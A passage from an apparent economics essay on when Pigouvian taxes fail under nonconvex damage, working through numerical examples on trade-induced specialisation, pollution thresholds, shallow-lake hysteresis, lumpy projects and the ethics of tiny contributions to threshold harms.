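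The theorem is less discouraging for the valley because it concerns a single scheme that has to work everywhere, and in the valley two more figures, the value of each extreme, would be enough. Murty proposes supplementing prices with quantities, following Duncan Foley's work on public goods. In Foley's scheme, the people who share a good decide unanimously how much of it they want and how to pay for it, while producers respond to market prices. A group in the valley deciding this way could at least compare the two extremes, whereas setting a tax equal to current damage involves no such comparison.

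### What trade does to the mixed outcome

The valley is unstable partly because it can sell everything it makes at fixed prices. Suppose the pass closes, so the residents have to live on their own output, and they spend half their income on each good. The frontier is unchanged, but vegetables now get more expensive as they get scarcer, which draws workers back to growing them. The best outcome is about 41.4 units of each good, with a tax on metal of about 29 per cent of its price. No other outcome satisfies the tax rule, and small adjustments from either side lead to it. So an inward-bending frontier does not always mean several candidate optima. The number also depends on how easily people can replace one good with the other, and trade makes that much easier.

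Copeland and Taylor develop this contrast in *Trade, spatial separation, and the environment* (1999). They note that economists knew Baumol and Bradford's result well but made little use of it, partly because most policy analysis looked at one market at a time. Some, such as Burrows (1986), also doubted its practical importance. *Land Development and Pigouvian Taxes*, a paper on peatland, for instance, lists the result briefly among the issues raised about Pigouvian taxes, apart from whether anyone can apply them.

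Copeland and Taylor's model has a smokestack industry, a farming industry and no pollution policy. Pollution runs down a stock of environmental capital, which recovers over time, and farm productivity depends on that stock. The pollution stays inside the country and does harm only by making farms less productive. The country's long-run production frontier bends inward, but without trade the country still settles at a single stable mix of the two goods, because people spend a fixed share of their income on each.

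When a small country opens to trade at world prices equal to its own, it has no immediate reason to change anything, but its mix of farming and smokestack industry becomes unstable. A slight rise in smokestack output lowers farm productivity, and because world prices don't respond, workers keep leaving the farms until nobody is farming. A slight fall sets off the reverse. Like the valley, the model has three possible long-run outcomes, and only the two specialised ones are stable. If the world price of manufactures is slightly above the home price, the country moves to smokestacks, and if it is slightly below, to farming. A very small price difference can therefore cause a very large change in the environment.

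The direction of specialization can matter, as in this example with invented numbers that fit the model. Suppose each of 100 workers can make one unit of manufactures or grow √(100 − 0.72*M*) units of food, where *M* is the country's output of manufactures. People spend half of their income on each good. A closed country makes 50 units of manufactures and 400 of food, and one unit of manufactures exchanges for 8 of food. If it opens to trade at that price and specializes in farming, the environment recovers, each worker grows 10 units, and the country can consume 62.5 units of manufactures and 500 of food. If it specializes in manufactures, it makes 100 units, sells half of them for 400 units of food, and consumes exactly what it did before. Copeland and Taylor prove that a small country gains from trade in their model, or at least doesn't lose in a case like this one, but here specializing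 in farming leaves it 25 per cent better off than specializing in manufactures.

When two identical countries are large enough to move world prices, one of them can lose from trade. If people spend more than half of their income on manufactures, both countries gain, because trade separates most of the smokestacks from the farms. If that share is small enough, one country makes all the manufactures and still has to farm. With a share of one fifth and the same productivity formula, that country's output of manufactures rises from 20 units to about 44, and its farm productivity falls by about 11 per cent. Its workers can buy about 11 per cent less food and no more manufactures than before. Workers in the other country, which only farms, can buy about 8 per cent more food or 21 per cent more manufactures.

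Such losses are more likely where the environment recovers quickly and the harm to farming is weak. A country whose farms are badly damaged stops farming, so further damage causes it no further loss. If the damage is slight, the country keeps farming and bears the loss, though Copeland and Taylor suspect that the loss is then smaller.

Trade can also lock in the wrong pattern of specialization. Suppose one country's environment recovers from pollution faster than the other's. Its food is cheaper before trade, so when trade opens it exports food and the other country takes on the polluting manufacturing. But if demand for manufactures is low enough that the manufacturing country keeps some farms, world output would be higher with manufacturing in the country that recovers faster. The market doesn't correct this, because each country's current productivity reflects the industry it already has.

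Several of the model's assumptions favour these results. If workers can move freely between regions of the same country, the two industries separate at home and trade adds nothing. If production needs more than labour, the frontier may bend outward in some stretches and inward in others, and opening to trade would then cause a large shift without complete specialisation. Copeland and Taylor say that free trade could never cause losses if pollution policy correctly reflected long-run damage and adjusted as trade changed conditions. A tax that follows current damage to farms would not meet that condition, because it would be zero in a country that has stopped farming.

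## Checking for thresholds in the damage

Marginal damage can be zero where damage has levelled off because the harm has already happened, but also just below a threshold, where it hasn't happened yet. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, give the example of a river that can absorb a certain amount of waste but may lose all its oxygen under a heavier load. The cost of going past that point can be extremely high.

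### When the regulator knows where the threshold is

Suppose the factory from the first worked example pours waste into a river, and its marginal benefit is still 100 − *e*. The river absorbs up to 40 units without harm, but anything more kills the fish, a loss of 3,000. At 40 units the factory gains 3,200 and does no harm. At 100 units it gains 5,000, but the loss of the fish reduces the net benefit to 2,000, so the best outcome is 40 units.

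A regulator can't find the tax that leads there by measuring marginal damage. Marginal damage is zero below 40 units, and zero again above 40 because the fish are already dead. At exactly 40 it is undefined. One more unit does 3,000 of damage, but so does half a unit (6,000 per unit) or a tenth of a unit (30,000 per unit), so the figure keeps rising as the step gets smaller. A regulator who charges measured marginal damage will therefore set a tax of zero, whether she measures before or after the fish die.

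The right tax at the threshold, as at any other target, is the factory's own marginal benefit there, which is 60 in this example. The tax would be the same if the fish were worth 30,000, because the size of the loss determines only whether the regulator should protect the river at all. If the fish were worth less than 1,800, the best outcome would be 100 units and no tax.

A small mistake about the factory is very costly only if it makes the tax too low. With a tax of 61, the factory emits 39 units and society loses about 60. With a tax of 59, it emits 41 units, the fish die, and society loses about 2,940. Oates and Baumol thought that taxes alone were unreliable near a threshold whose location is fairly well known, because regulators seldom know how strongly or how quickly polluters will respond. They suggested adding a ceiling on each polluter's emissions. Here a limit of 40 units would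 protect the fish even if the tax were too low.

### When the threshold is uncertain

Oates and Baumol also pointed out that the same waste may be fairly harmless in a full river and very dangerous in a drought. Even when conditions are steady, the regulator may not know how much waste the river can absorb. Suppose discharging waste is worth 10 a unit to several firms, and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 1,000. The regulator's best estimate of the threshold is 100 units, but her uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the threshold lies between 90 and 110.

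Expected damage is the loss multiplied by the chance of having crossed the threshold. At *a* units of waste it is 1,000 × Φ((*a* − 100)/10), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near 1,000, with no jump. Its slope, which is expected marginal damage, is 100 times the height of the standard bell curve at (*a* − 100)/10.

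| Waste | Chance of crossing | Expected damage | Marginal damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.4 | 699 |
| 83.4 | 4.8% | 48 | 10 | 785.5 |
| 90 | 16% | 159 | 24 | 741 |
| 100 | 50% | 500 | 40 | 500 |
| 116.6 | 95% | 952 | 10 | 214 |
| 150 | almost 100% | 1,000 | almost 0 | 500 |
| 200 | almost 100% | 1,000 | almost 0 | 1,000 |

Marginal damage equals the marginal benefit of 10 at two levels of waste. Net benefit is at a local maximum at 83.4 units, where marginal damage is rising, and at a local minimum at 116.6 units, where marginal damage is falling. Comparing marginal with average damage does not reveal the problem at 116.6 units, because marginal damage is still above the average of about 8.2. The regulator has to check whether marginal damage is falling.

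Beyond 116.6 units, each extra unit adds 10 of benefit and less than 10 of expected damage, so net value rises again. If the firms can produce at most 150 units, net value reaches only 500, and 83.4 units is best. If they can produce 200, it reaches 1,000, and it is better to give up the river. The best output changes when capacity passes about 179 units. Measurements near 83.4 units can't show which output is best, because that depends on how much the firms could produce and on whether the loss stops at 1,000. Oates and Baumol warned that there may be a series of thresholds. With a second loss of 1,000 at 160 units, producing 200 units would have a net value of zero.

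The tax is also harder to set than it appears from the table. Every unit is worth 10, so a tax of 10 gives the firms no reason to choose 83.4 units over any other amount. A flat tax can lead them to choose that amount if each unit is worth slightly less than the one before, but a small change in the tax may then change the number of units a lot. Suppose the first unit is worth 12 and the value falls by 0.024 with each further unit. A tax of 10 leads to about 83 units. A tax of 9.5 leads to about 104, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 5 to 66 per cent.

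### How uncertainty changes the right amount of caution

Some writers argue that uncertainty makes a threshold less worrying. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012), a post on the blog Pannell Discussions, advises managers not to act as if they were at a cliff edge. In its example, preventing a small increase that would cross a known threshold cuts the chance of a bad outcome by 100 per cent, but the same step cuts it by only 4 per cent if the threshold's location is uncertain. A reader commented that this makes marginal analysis usable again, since the regulator can weigh a marginal change in the probability of a non-marginal event.

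That is correct at the expected location of the threshold, where going from 99 to 101 units of waste in the river raises the chance of crossing by about 8 percentage points instead of 100. But uncertainty also moves some of the risk to lower levels of waste. At 83.4 units, marginal damage would be zero if the regulator knew that the threshold was at 100, and uncertainty raises it to 10. The best level of waste therefore falls from 100 units to 83.4. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) recounts a related argument by Karl-Göran Mäler about an ecosystem's resilience, or its capacity to absorb a shock. A little extra resilience is worth nothing with perfect knowledge and control, because it doesn't change the risk of a sudden shift, but it has a positive price under uncertainty.

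More uncertainty doesn't always call for more caution. If the firms can produce at most 150 units of waste, the best level is about 97 units when the standard deviation is 1 and about 83 when it is 10. The best level reaches its lowest point, about 76, at a standard deviation of 24, and then rises. Once the standard deviation passes about 30, the best level jumps to 150 units, because the regulator knows so little that cutting waste by a unit barely changes the chance of crossing the threshold.

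Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, find the same pattern in a model that runs over time. Part of the pollution carries over from each period to the next, and the ecosystem adds more whenever pollution is above a threshold. Random variation in whether the system crosses the threshold, however small, makes the value of the ecosystem change smoothly even at that point. As uncertainty grows, whether from randomness in nature or from the manager's ignorance of where the threshold lies, precaution may rise at first but eventually falls. Several earlier studies had concluded that more uncertainty about a reversible threshold always increases precaution. In the published version, *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, Brozović and Schlenker (2011) suggest that the pattern helps explain why regulators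 often give conflicting arguments about how far to cut pollution.

The best policy also depends on whether the threshold moves. Suppose it is fixed but unknown, and the firms have already discharged 90 units without killing the fish. The threshold must then be above 90, so cutting back would not reduce the risk, while one more unit would cause about 29 of expected damage. The best choice is to stay at 90, even though a regulator starting from nothing would have stopped near 83. Li and colleagues trace this result to Tsur and Zemel, who found a range of starting points from which the best policy is to stay put. If the threshold moves with the weather, the fish surviving 90 units last year is little evidence of what they can survive this year, and the figures in the table still apply.

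Learning of this kind can make the best carbon tax grow faster than the economy or more slowly, and Li and colleagues describe a model of climate tipping points for each case.

A tax should include only the risk that the activity changes. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the risk of an asteroid strike, which people can't influence. Such a risk may be a reason to consume more now. A risk that rises with emissions is usually a reason to emit less, though that depends on how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time.

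Marginal damage can also badly understate the harm from a large expansion. In the river, marginal damage at 70 units is 0.44, so a regulator might expect another 20 units to do about 9 of damage, but they would do about 157. Li and colleagues describe a similar argument by Franklin and Pindyck that clearing enough of the Amazon might turn the rest into savanna. Adding up the loss from one hectare at a time may seriously undervalue the forest when people clear a lot of it, so Franklin and Pindyck calculate an average cost per hectare instead.

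### When crossing back takes more than crossing

In the cases so far, cutting the waste back below the threshold would be enough to prevent further losses, but many ecosystems are harder to restore. *The Economics of Non-Convex Ecosystems* (Dasgupta and Mäler, 2003) introduces a set of papers on how accounting for such systems changes economic analysis. According to the publisher's description of the book version, recovery may follow a different path from the decline and be costly, so a mistake in management may cost much more than people expect.

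Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw first circulated the book's study of shallow lakes as a working paper, *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2000). Fertiliser and waste water carry phosphorus into a lake, and the phosphorus feeds algae. The algae cloud the water, and the plants on the bottom die from lack of light. The animals that lived among the plants die too, including water fleas that eat algae. The lake can then change quickly from clear to a murky green.

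In the model, *x* is the amount of phosphorus in the algae and *a* is the loading, meaning the phosphorus that people add in each period:

dx/dt = *a* − *bx* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

The term *bx* is the phosphorus that the lake loses, for example through outflow. The last term is the phosphorus that the lake releases from within, and like the expected damage to the river, it is S-shaped. Mäler and colleagues set *b* at 0.6. Solving the equation for the levels at which phosphorus stops changing gives these results:

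| Loading | Phosphorus if the lake starts clear | Phosphorus if it starts murky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.090 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 0.100 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.103 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

As loading rises, the lake stays clear until about 0.102 and then flips. Bringing loading back to 0.100 doesn't clear it. Loading has to fall below about 0.090, after which it can return to 0.100 with the lake still clear. Ecologists and economists use the term hysteresis for this dependence on the past. If *b* is 0.5 or less, a flip is permanent unless somebody changes the lake itself, for instance by adding certain fish. If *b* is above about 0.65, the lake never flips. Estimates of *b* for real lakes vary considerably, so a regulator may not know which kind of lake she has.

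Mäler and colleagues measure welfare as the benefit to farming, given by the logarithm of loading, minus the harm from phosphorus, *cx*². When *c* is 1, the best loading is about 0.100, only about 2 per cent below the flip. At that loading, the difference between a clear lake and a murky one is worth as much to society as the farming benefit of multiplying the loading by 2.4. When *c* is 0.36 or less, farming matters enough that the murky lake is best. When *c* is somewhat higher, there are two local optima, and the regulator has to compare their totals, as she did with the river.

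The lake gives some warning of the flip, unlike the river with its known threshold. In the model, long-run marginal damage is about 3 when loading is 0.090 and about 10 at the best loading, and it grows without limit as loading nears 0.102. A regulator would see this increase only if she knew the long-run curve, because phosphorus builds up gradually. Brozović and Schlenker cite ecologists who find that monitoring an ecosystem in one state has little or no power to predict how close it is to another.

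### Taxing several users of the same lake

If two communities share the lake and each is left to choose its own loading, they will pollute too much, because each gets the whole benefit of its own farming but bears only half of the harm. Mäler and colleagues find two equilibria in which neither community wants to change its loading. In one, total loading is 0.1012 and the lake is clear, though very close to the flip. In the other, total loading is 0.2108 and the lake is murky. Welfare in the first is almost as high as in the best outcome, but in the second it is so much lower that each community would give up about three quarters of its best loading to avoid it.

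The outcome the communities reach depends on how much phosphorus the lake contains at the start. A threshold may also make cooperation easier, because every user has a reason to avoid crossing it. Diekert notes that a catastrophic threshold can help users coordinate even if no one enforces an agreement, but that people almost never know exactly where such thresholds lie.

A tax on loading could correct the communities' incentives. The ideal tax at each moment equals the harm that a unit of loading does to the other users, counting all the later effects of the phosphorus it adds. Mäler and colleagues point out that it would be very difficult for the regulator to change this tax continuously, so they also study a constant tax. The constant tax is an ordinary Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm that a unit of loading does to the other users once the lake has settled at the best long-run level.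 With *n* communities and best total loading *a*\*, it is (*n* − 1)/*a*\*.

With two communities, the constant tax brings the lake to the best long-run level, though not along the ideal path. Even if the lake starts murky, the communities cut their loading far enough for it to clear.

With 100 communities, the same rule can fail. The best outcome, a clear lake with phosphorus of 0.35, is still stable, but so is a murky lake with phosphorus of about 1.00. Total loading is almost the same in both, at about 0.101 and 0.1005 respectively. The tax has brought loading to the right level, but that level is too high for a lake that has already flipped to recover.

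The difference comes from how much each community suffers from its own pollution. With two communities, each bears half of the harm, so a murky lake gives each a strong reason to cut back further than it would under the tax alone. With 100, each bears only 1 per cent, and nearly all of its incentive comes from the tax, which stays the same when the lake turns murky. To clear the lake, a regulator of many small users would need a higher tax for a while. In the model, loading has to fall by more than about 11 per cent from its long-run level. With many users, loading is roughly inversely proportional to the tax, so the tax would have to be about 13 per cent higher, or more if she wants the lake to clear quickly. Once it has cleared, she could return to the constant tax.

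The valley in the last section needed a similar temporary tax to move from metal to vegetables, but there the regulator had to charge more than measured damage. Marginal damage is higher in the murky lake than in the clear one, so measured damage at least points her in the right direction.

Other work on lakes supports acting in two steps. Li and colleagues report that, for a lake polluted by an industry, Heijdra and Heijnen found it best to force deep cuts in pollution first, even at heavy cost, and to switch to an ordinary corrective policy once the lake had recovered. In later work, Heijdra and Heijnen found that requiring firms to clean up was more efficient in this setting than taxing them. Li and colleagues conclude that price policies may fail where ecosystems can shift suddenly, and that limits on quantity could suit these cases better. In the lake with 100 communities, however, a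 permanent limit of 0.101 on total loading would leave the lake just as murky as the tax does. The limit would have to be below 0.090 until the lake cleared.

The success of the constant tax with two communities also depends on how they behave. Mäler and colleagues assume that each community commits at the start to a plan for its loading. If communities instead respond to the state of the lake, each has a reason to pollute more, because it knows the others will cut back when the water gets worse. Mäler and colleagues expect this to leave more phosphorus in the lake, but they could not solve that version of the model.

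*On the Optimal Taxation of Common-Pool Resources* (Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues, 2010) looks for taxes that change with the condition of the lake and lead its users to follow the best path. According to Li and colleagues, this line of work compared a constant tax with taxes that follow a linear, quadratic or cubic formula. None was perfect, and each added complication brought a smaller improvement than the last.

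## Checking whether a single action is small enough to price at the margin

Each community around the lake could cut its loading by as little as it liked, but building a dam or a smelter is a lumpy action, meaning one that must be done whole or not at all and is large enough to change marginal damage. The earlier checks looked for damage curves whose shape can mislead a regulator, but a Pigouvian tax on a lumpy action can fail even when the damage curve is well-behaved.

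### How small an actor has to be

Each polluter weighs a per-unit tax against its own benefit. The tax reflects the harm correctly only if the damage per unit stays the same whatever the polluter decides. Hammond (1994), in *Four Characterizations of Constrained Pareto Efficiency in Continuum Economies with Widespread Externalities*, calls an externality widespread if each individual has negligible power to influence its effect on other people. His examples include greenhouse gases, pesticide residues in aquifers and traffic congestion in a city. Harm within a family or a local club is not widespread.

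In a finite population, nobody's influence is exactly zero. Hammond therefore treats people as a continuum, like the points on a line from 0 to 1, and takes the externality to be the average of what they all emit. Removing any finite number of points leaves the average unchanged. Economists use the same device to model markets in which no shopper can influence prices.

In this setting, a Pigouvian tax allocates a given total of harm efficiently, whether or not the damage is convex. With the total fixed, no further trade in goods or pollution rights can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. But the tax does not determine what the total should be. Hammond treats that as a separate problem of collective choice, and says Baumol and Oates were wrong to blame it on nonconvexity. So a regulator whose polluters are all small still needs the earlier checks to choose the total.

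An actor can do harm even when it is too small to change marginal damage. If one more driver delays 1,000 others by a second each, the total delay is about 17 minutes. The next driver does almost the same harm, so the same charge works for both.

### Charging for one large action

Suppose damage is *E*², where *E* is total emissions, and existing firms emit 4 units. A new plant would either open and emit 2 units or not open at all. Opening it would raise damage from 16 to 36, so its incremental harm is 20. The plant should open if it is worth more than 20.

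Marginal damage is 2*E*, which is 8 before the plant opens and 12 afterwards. If the regulator charges 8 a unit, the plant pays 16, and a plant worth 18 opens although it makes society 2 worse off. If she charges 12, the plant pays 24, and a plant worth 22 stays shut although it would make society 2 better off. A Pigouvian tax is defined as marginal damage at the intended outcome, so if she intends the plant worth 22 to open, the tax is 12, which keeps it shut.

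She could charge 10 a unit, the marginal damage at the halfway point, and collect exactly 20. But that rate is right only for a plant that adds 2 units. One that adds 1 unit should pay 9 a unit, and one that adds 4 should pay 12.

If the damage curve is smooth and an action raises marginal damage by some percentage, the incremental harm exceeds the charge set beforehand by about half that percentage. Here marginal damage rises by 50 per cent, and the harm of 20 is 25 per cent more than the charge of 16. A workshop that added 0.2 units would raise marginal damage by 5 per cent, and its harm would exceed the charge by only 2.5 per cent.

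The direction of the error depends on the shape of the damage curve. The table compares this plant with two cases from earlier sections. In one, a foundry emits either 60 units of smoke or none, next to the laundry that closes at 50. In the other, a factory raises the waste in the river from 38 units to 43, past the threshold of 40 that kills the fish.

| Damage | Charge set before the action | Charge set after it | Incremental harm |
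|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| Levels off | 120 | 0 | 100 |
| Jumps at a threshold | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

When damage levels off, the charge set before the action blocks some good actions and the charge set after it lets bad ones through, which is the reverse of the first case. At the threshold, the factory goes ahead even if the extra waste is worth almost nothing to it.

These figures hold everyone else's emissions fixed. If the regulator can also ask other firms to cut back, a large newcomer does less harm. Suppose the existing firms' marginal benefit is 12 − *x* when they emit *x* units, so they emit 4 units at a tax of 8. Once the plant opens, they should ideally cut back to about 2.67 units, and the tax rises to 9.33. Damage then rises by about 5.8 and the other firms lose about 11.6 by cutting back, so the plant costs society about 17.3 in all. The plant's tax bill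 would be 16 at the old rate, which is too low, and 18.7 at the new rate, which is too high. In *Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs*, Collinge and Oates (1982) note that earlier studies seem to have missed the cost to the other firms.

### Taxes and the number of firms

A tax has to lead each firm to choose correctly both how much to emit and whether to operate at all. Collinge and Oates require that the value of a firm's last unit of output equal its marginal cost, and that the value of all its output be at least its total cost, with harm to others included in both costs. With one polluter and rising marginal damage, a tax can meet the first condition and fail the second. The factory with the fixed cost in the first section closed for this reason, since its tax bill was twice the damage it did. If marginal damage falls as emissions rise, the tax bill is less than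 the damage, and a firm may enter even though it costs society more than it is worth. Collinge and Oates propose a permit system that would make a large polluter pay for all the harm it adds.

Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, argue that a Pigouvian tax can fail in the long run even if every firm is small. They assume a competitive industry of identical firms, each with an output at which its average cost is lowest. Competition drives firms to that output in the long run. A tax per unit of output doesn't change it, because the tax raises average cost by the same amount at every level of output. The tax therefore changes the number of firms but not their size, although the damage may depend on both.

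Suppose a steel firm pays 100 + *q*² to make *q* tons. Its cost per ton is lowest at 10 tons, where it is 20. Lighting the furnace also releases smoke that does 44 of damage, however much steel the firm makes. If we count the damage, the cost per ton is lowest at 12 tons, where it is 24. Including the damage, 12,000 tons cost 288,000 if 1,000 firms make 12 tons each, and 292,800 if 1,200 firms make 10 tons each. No tax per ton can get firms to make 12 tons each, because they will make 10 whatever the rate.

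Carlton and Loury propose adding a lump-sum charge or subsidy for each firm. Here it is a charge of 44. They note that the tax alone is enough when damage depends only on total output, not on how many firms produce it.

The reply to Carlton and Loury relies on Plott's point that the tax should be on the smoke. Each steel firm then pays 44 when it lights its furnace, and it expands to 12 tons to spread that cost. Kohn (1985), in *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Optimal Number of Firms*, shows that an emissions tax leads to the efficient number of firms in a model of a whole economy, where the tax also changes wages and other input prices. The model assumes emissions are proportional to output. Kohn (1986), in *The Rate of Emission and the Optimal Scale of the Polluting Firm*, drops this assumption and finds that the efficient firm size is still the one with the lowest average cost, including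 the emissions tax. Kohn had first described Carlton and Loury's tax as a tax on emissions, but corrected this in the later paper.

The two taxes may often have the same effect on the size of firms. Kohn found that an official American compilation of air pollution data nearly always gives emissions as a fixed amount per ton of product. The exception he discusses is diesel generators on ships, where emissions of three pollutants per gallon of fuel first fall and then rise as the generators get bigger. He warns, though, that the compilers presumably measured plants of an efficient size, so their figures may not show how emissions vary with output. *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality* (Spulber, 1985) points out that an output tax also gives firms no reason to burn cleaner fuel or treat their smoke.

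On the number of firms, the reply succeeds only if each firm is small. Suppose that ten workshops apply to open instead of the plant, each emitting 0.2 units and worth 2.2. Together they would match the plant's emissions of 2 units and its value of 22, and admitting all ten would gain society 2. Admitting only eight is better, because it gains 2.24. A tax of 11 a unit is then right, since each workshop pays 2.2, exactly the harm it adds given the other seven. Together the eight pay 17.6 for 15.36 of harm, but the difference doesn't deter any workshop that should open.

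Spulber interprets this difference as rent. Society owns the air and supplies a service by absorbing smoke, and as with land, users who compete for it pay more than it costs to provide. But if one entrant is large enough to change marginal damage, its tax bill exceeds the harm it adds, and the tax can keep out a firm that should enter. Kohn likewise says the problem arises when a firm's departure would reduce damage by much less than its tax bill. A regulator can make that comparison for any large polluter.

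### Choosing among projects that don't fit together

Pricing is harder when several indivisible actions share a limited capacity for pollution. Suppose pollution does no harm up to 10 units and ruinous harm above that, and a government is considering three projects.

| Project | Pollution | Benefit | Benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| Small A | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| Small B | 5 | 45 | 9 |

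The large project and either small one would together produce 11 units, which exceeds the limit of 10, so the government can have either the large project, worth 60, or both small ones, worth 90. The two small ones are best, but they go ahead only if the price per unit is 9 or less, and then the large project, which is worth 10 per unit, goes ahead too. Together the three produce 16 units. At a price between 9 and 10, only the large project goes ahead. No uniform price leads to the best outcome, and a market in ten permits has no price at which buyers want exactly ten.

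A price per unit ranks projects by benefit per unit, which puts the large project first. This ranking would be a good guide if the projects were divisible. The best plan would then be all of the large project and four-fifths of a small one, worth 96 in total, and a price of 9 would support it. Because the projects can't be divided, choosing the large one leaves 4 units that nobody can use.

As Arrow's point about indivisibilities suggests, the difficulty shrinks when each project is small compared with the limit. Suppose there are 100 large projects, 200 small ones and room for 1,000 units. The best plan is to do all of the large projects and 80 of the small ones, for a total value of 9,600. A price of about 9 produces this plan if the small projects differ slightly in value, so that only the best 80 are worth doing at that price.

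Measuring each project's incremental harm correctly does not solve the problem either. If both small projects have started, adding the large one would be ruinous, so the regulator rightly refuses it. But if the large project has started first, she rightly refuses each small one for the same reason, and society is left with 60 instead of 90. Judging one action at a time, with the others held fixed, keeps whichever projects started first. She has to compare the totals of the possible combinations, as with valleys large enough to affect each other's prices.

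A charge that is not proportional to size can support the best outcome. If 5 units cost 40 and 6 units cost 65, both small projects go ahead and the large one doesn't. But the regulator can choose such a schedule only after she has worked out which projects she wants. Hammond and Villar (1997) reach a similar position from general theory in *Efficiency with Non-Convexities*. They treat large projects such as roads and railways, and even a private firm's decision to pay a significant set-up cost, as decisions about public goods. Once the community has fixed those decisions, ordinary prices are enough for everything else. Prices equal to marginal benefits are not enough for the public goods decisions, so Hammond and Villar use charges that vary with the whole plan.

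### Projects large enough to change the economy

The benefits of a large action can also be hard to value at the margin. Conventional cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's yearly gains and losses, discounted to the present. The discount rate usually allows for growth, since an extra pound is worth less to people who will be richer. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, examine projects large enough to change people's future wealth.

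Let *u*(*c*) be people's wellbeing at consumption *c*, and let a project add Δ to consumption. The conventional method values the gain at *u*′(*c*)Δ, the worth of one more unit times the number of units. Dietz and Hepburn prove that if this product equals the true gain, *u*(*c* + Δ) − *u*(*c*), in every period, a project has a positive discounted value exactly when it raises total wellbeing. They call a project non-marginal when the approximation fails. The error is zero if an extra pound is worth the same to rich and poor, and it can grow as the worth of an extra pound falls faster with income. If wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, the method overstates a one-off gain of 10 per cent by about 5 per cent. As with the plant, the error is about half the change in the value of an extra pound, which falls by about 10 per cent over the whole gain.

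An error of 5 per cent can reverse a decision. Suppose people consume 100 this year and 100 next year and care equally about both years, and their wellbeing each year is the logarithm of their consumption. The discount rate is then zero, so the conventional method gives a net gain of 1 for a project that costs 10 now and pays 11 next year. But wellbeing changes by ln 0.90 + ln 1.11, or about −0.001, so the project makes people slightly worse off. A tenth of the project, costing 1 and paying 1.1, would make them better off.

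Dietz and Hepburn give reasons to think the issue arises in practice. They note that of 103 estimates of the value of cutting carbon emissions in Richard Tol's 2005 review, 62 used a discount rate that took no account of how the cuts would affect growth. They apply their theory to global emissions cuts and to the Nam Theun II hydroelectric dam in Laos, a large project in a small economy. They conclude that marginal methods can plausibly produce large errors in a project's value and can also give the wrong answer on whether to go ahead. They acknowledge that few projects raise a country's consumption by 10 per cent in one year, but errors of one or two per cent a year can add up over decades.

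### Tiny contributions to a threshold harm

When harm occurs only at a threshold, one person's small contribution almost certainly does nothing. Very occasionally it is pivotal, meaning that it pushes the total over the threshold and causes all the harm. Philosophers disagree about how to count such a contribution, which matters for any charge on small contributors.

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that expected harm is what counts and that it normally equals the average harm. Suppose a wholesaler orders chickens in crates of 100, one crate for every 100 sold. A shopper who buys one chicken doesn't know how many have sold since the last order. She has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100 more, so her expected effect is one chicken, the same as the average. The size of the crate makes no difference, because a larger crate makes her less likely to trigger an order but makes that order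 larger in the same proportion.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this argument, which he also attributes to Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross, Derek Parfit and Allan Gibbard. He objects that supply chains have buffers, or slack that absorbs small changes in demand. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post about Julia Nefsky's survey of the debate, explains that knowing about buffers could make us much more confident that we are far from the threshold than averages suggest. The chance of being pivotal would then be far below 1 in 100.

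Suppose a shop orders 100 chickens a week, usually sells about 90 and throws the rest away. It cuts its order by 20 if it ever sells fewer than 80. Weekly sales follow a bell curve around 90 with a standard deviation of 3. If one regular customer stops buying, the chance that this pushes a week's sales below 80 is about 1 in 2,000, so she reduces the expected order by about a hundredth of a chicken. If twenty customers stop, sales almost certainly fall below 80 and the order drops by 20, an average of one chicken per customer.

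For this shop, Kagan's average is correct for the twenty customers taken together, and Budolfson's figure is correct for the first customer to stop. The expected effect of each further customer depends on how many have already stopped: it is about two-thirds of a chicken after five and about 2.6 chickens after ten. So evidence about a buffer can also raise a person's expected effect well above the average, if it shows that the buffer is nearly used up.

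Kagan's calculation requires that thresholds recur at regular intervals and that the person has no idea where the total stands between them. It also works over a longer period if the buffer follows past demand. For example, if the shop always orders 10 more chickens than it usually sells, one lost customer eventually reduces the order by one. Budolfson's objection holds when the buffer does not move with demand and there is good evidence that the total is well inside it.

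Even then, the objection applies to small groups as well as individuals. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a second post on the same blog, considers how many people would have to change their behaviour to breach the buffer. If that is more people than might realistically change, the group achieves nothing either. In the shop, five customers who stop together save only about two-thirds of a chicken in total.

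A threshold that never recurs is further from Kagan's case. In the river with the uncertain threshold, expected marginal damage at 83.4 units of waste was 10, while average damage was only about 0.6 a unit. At 150 units, average damage was nearly 7 and expected marginal damage was almost zero. With a one-off threshold, a regulator therefore can't infer the likely harm of one more unit from the average, and has to estimate the chance that this unit crosses the threshold.

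If she can estimate that chance, she can price small contributions at the margin. How small they must be depends on the spread of her uncertainty, which was 10 units in the river example. Starting from 83.4 units, one more unit adds about 11 to expected damage, close to the marginal charge of 10, but ten more add about 206, roughly twice the charge of 100. An action's share of the total can therefore be a misleading guide to whether it is small enough to price at the margin, whether the action is a drain, a dam or an AI training run.

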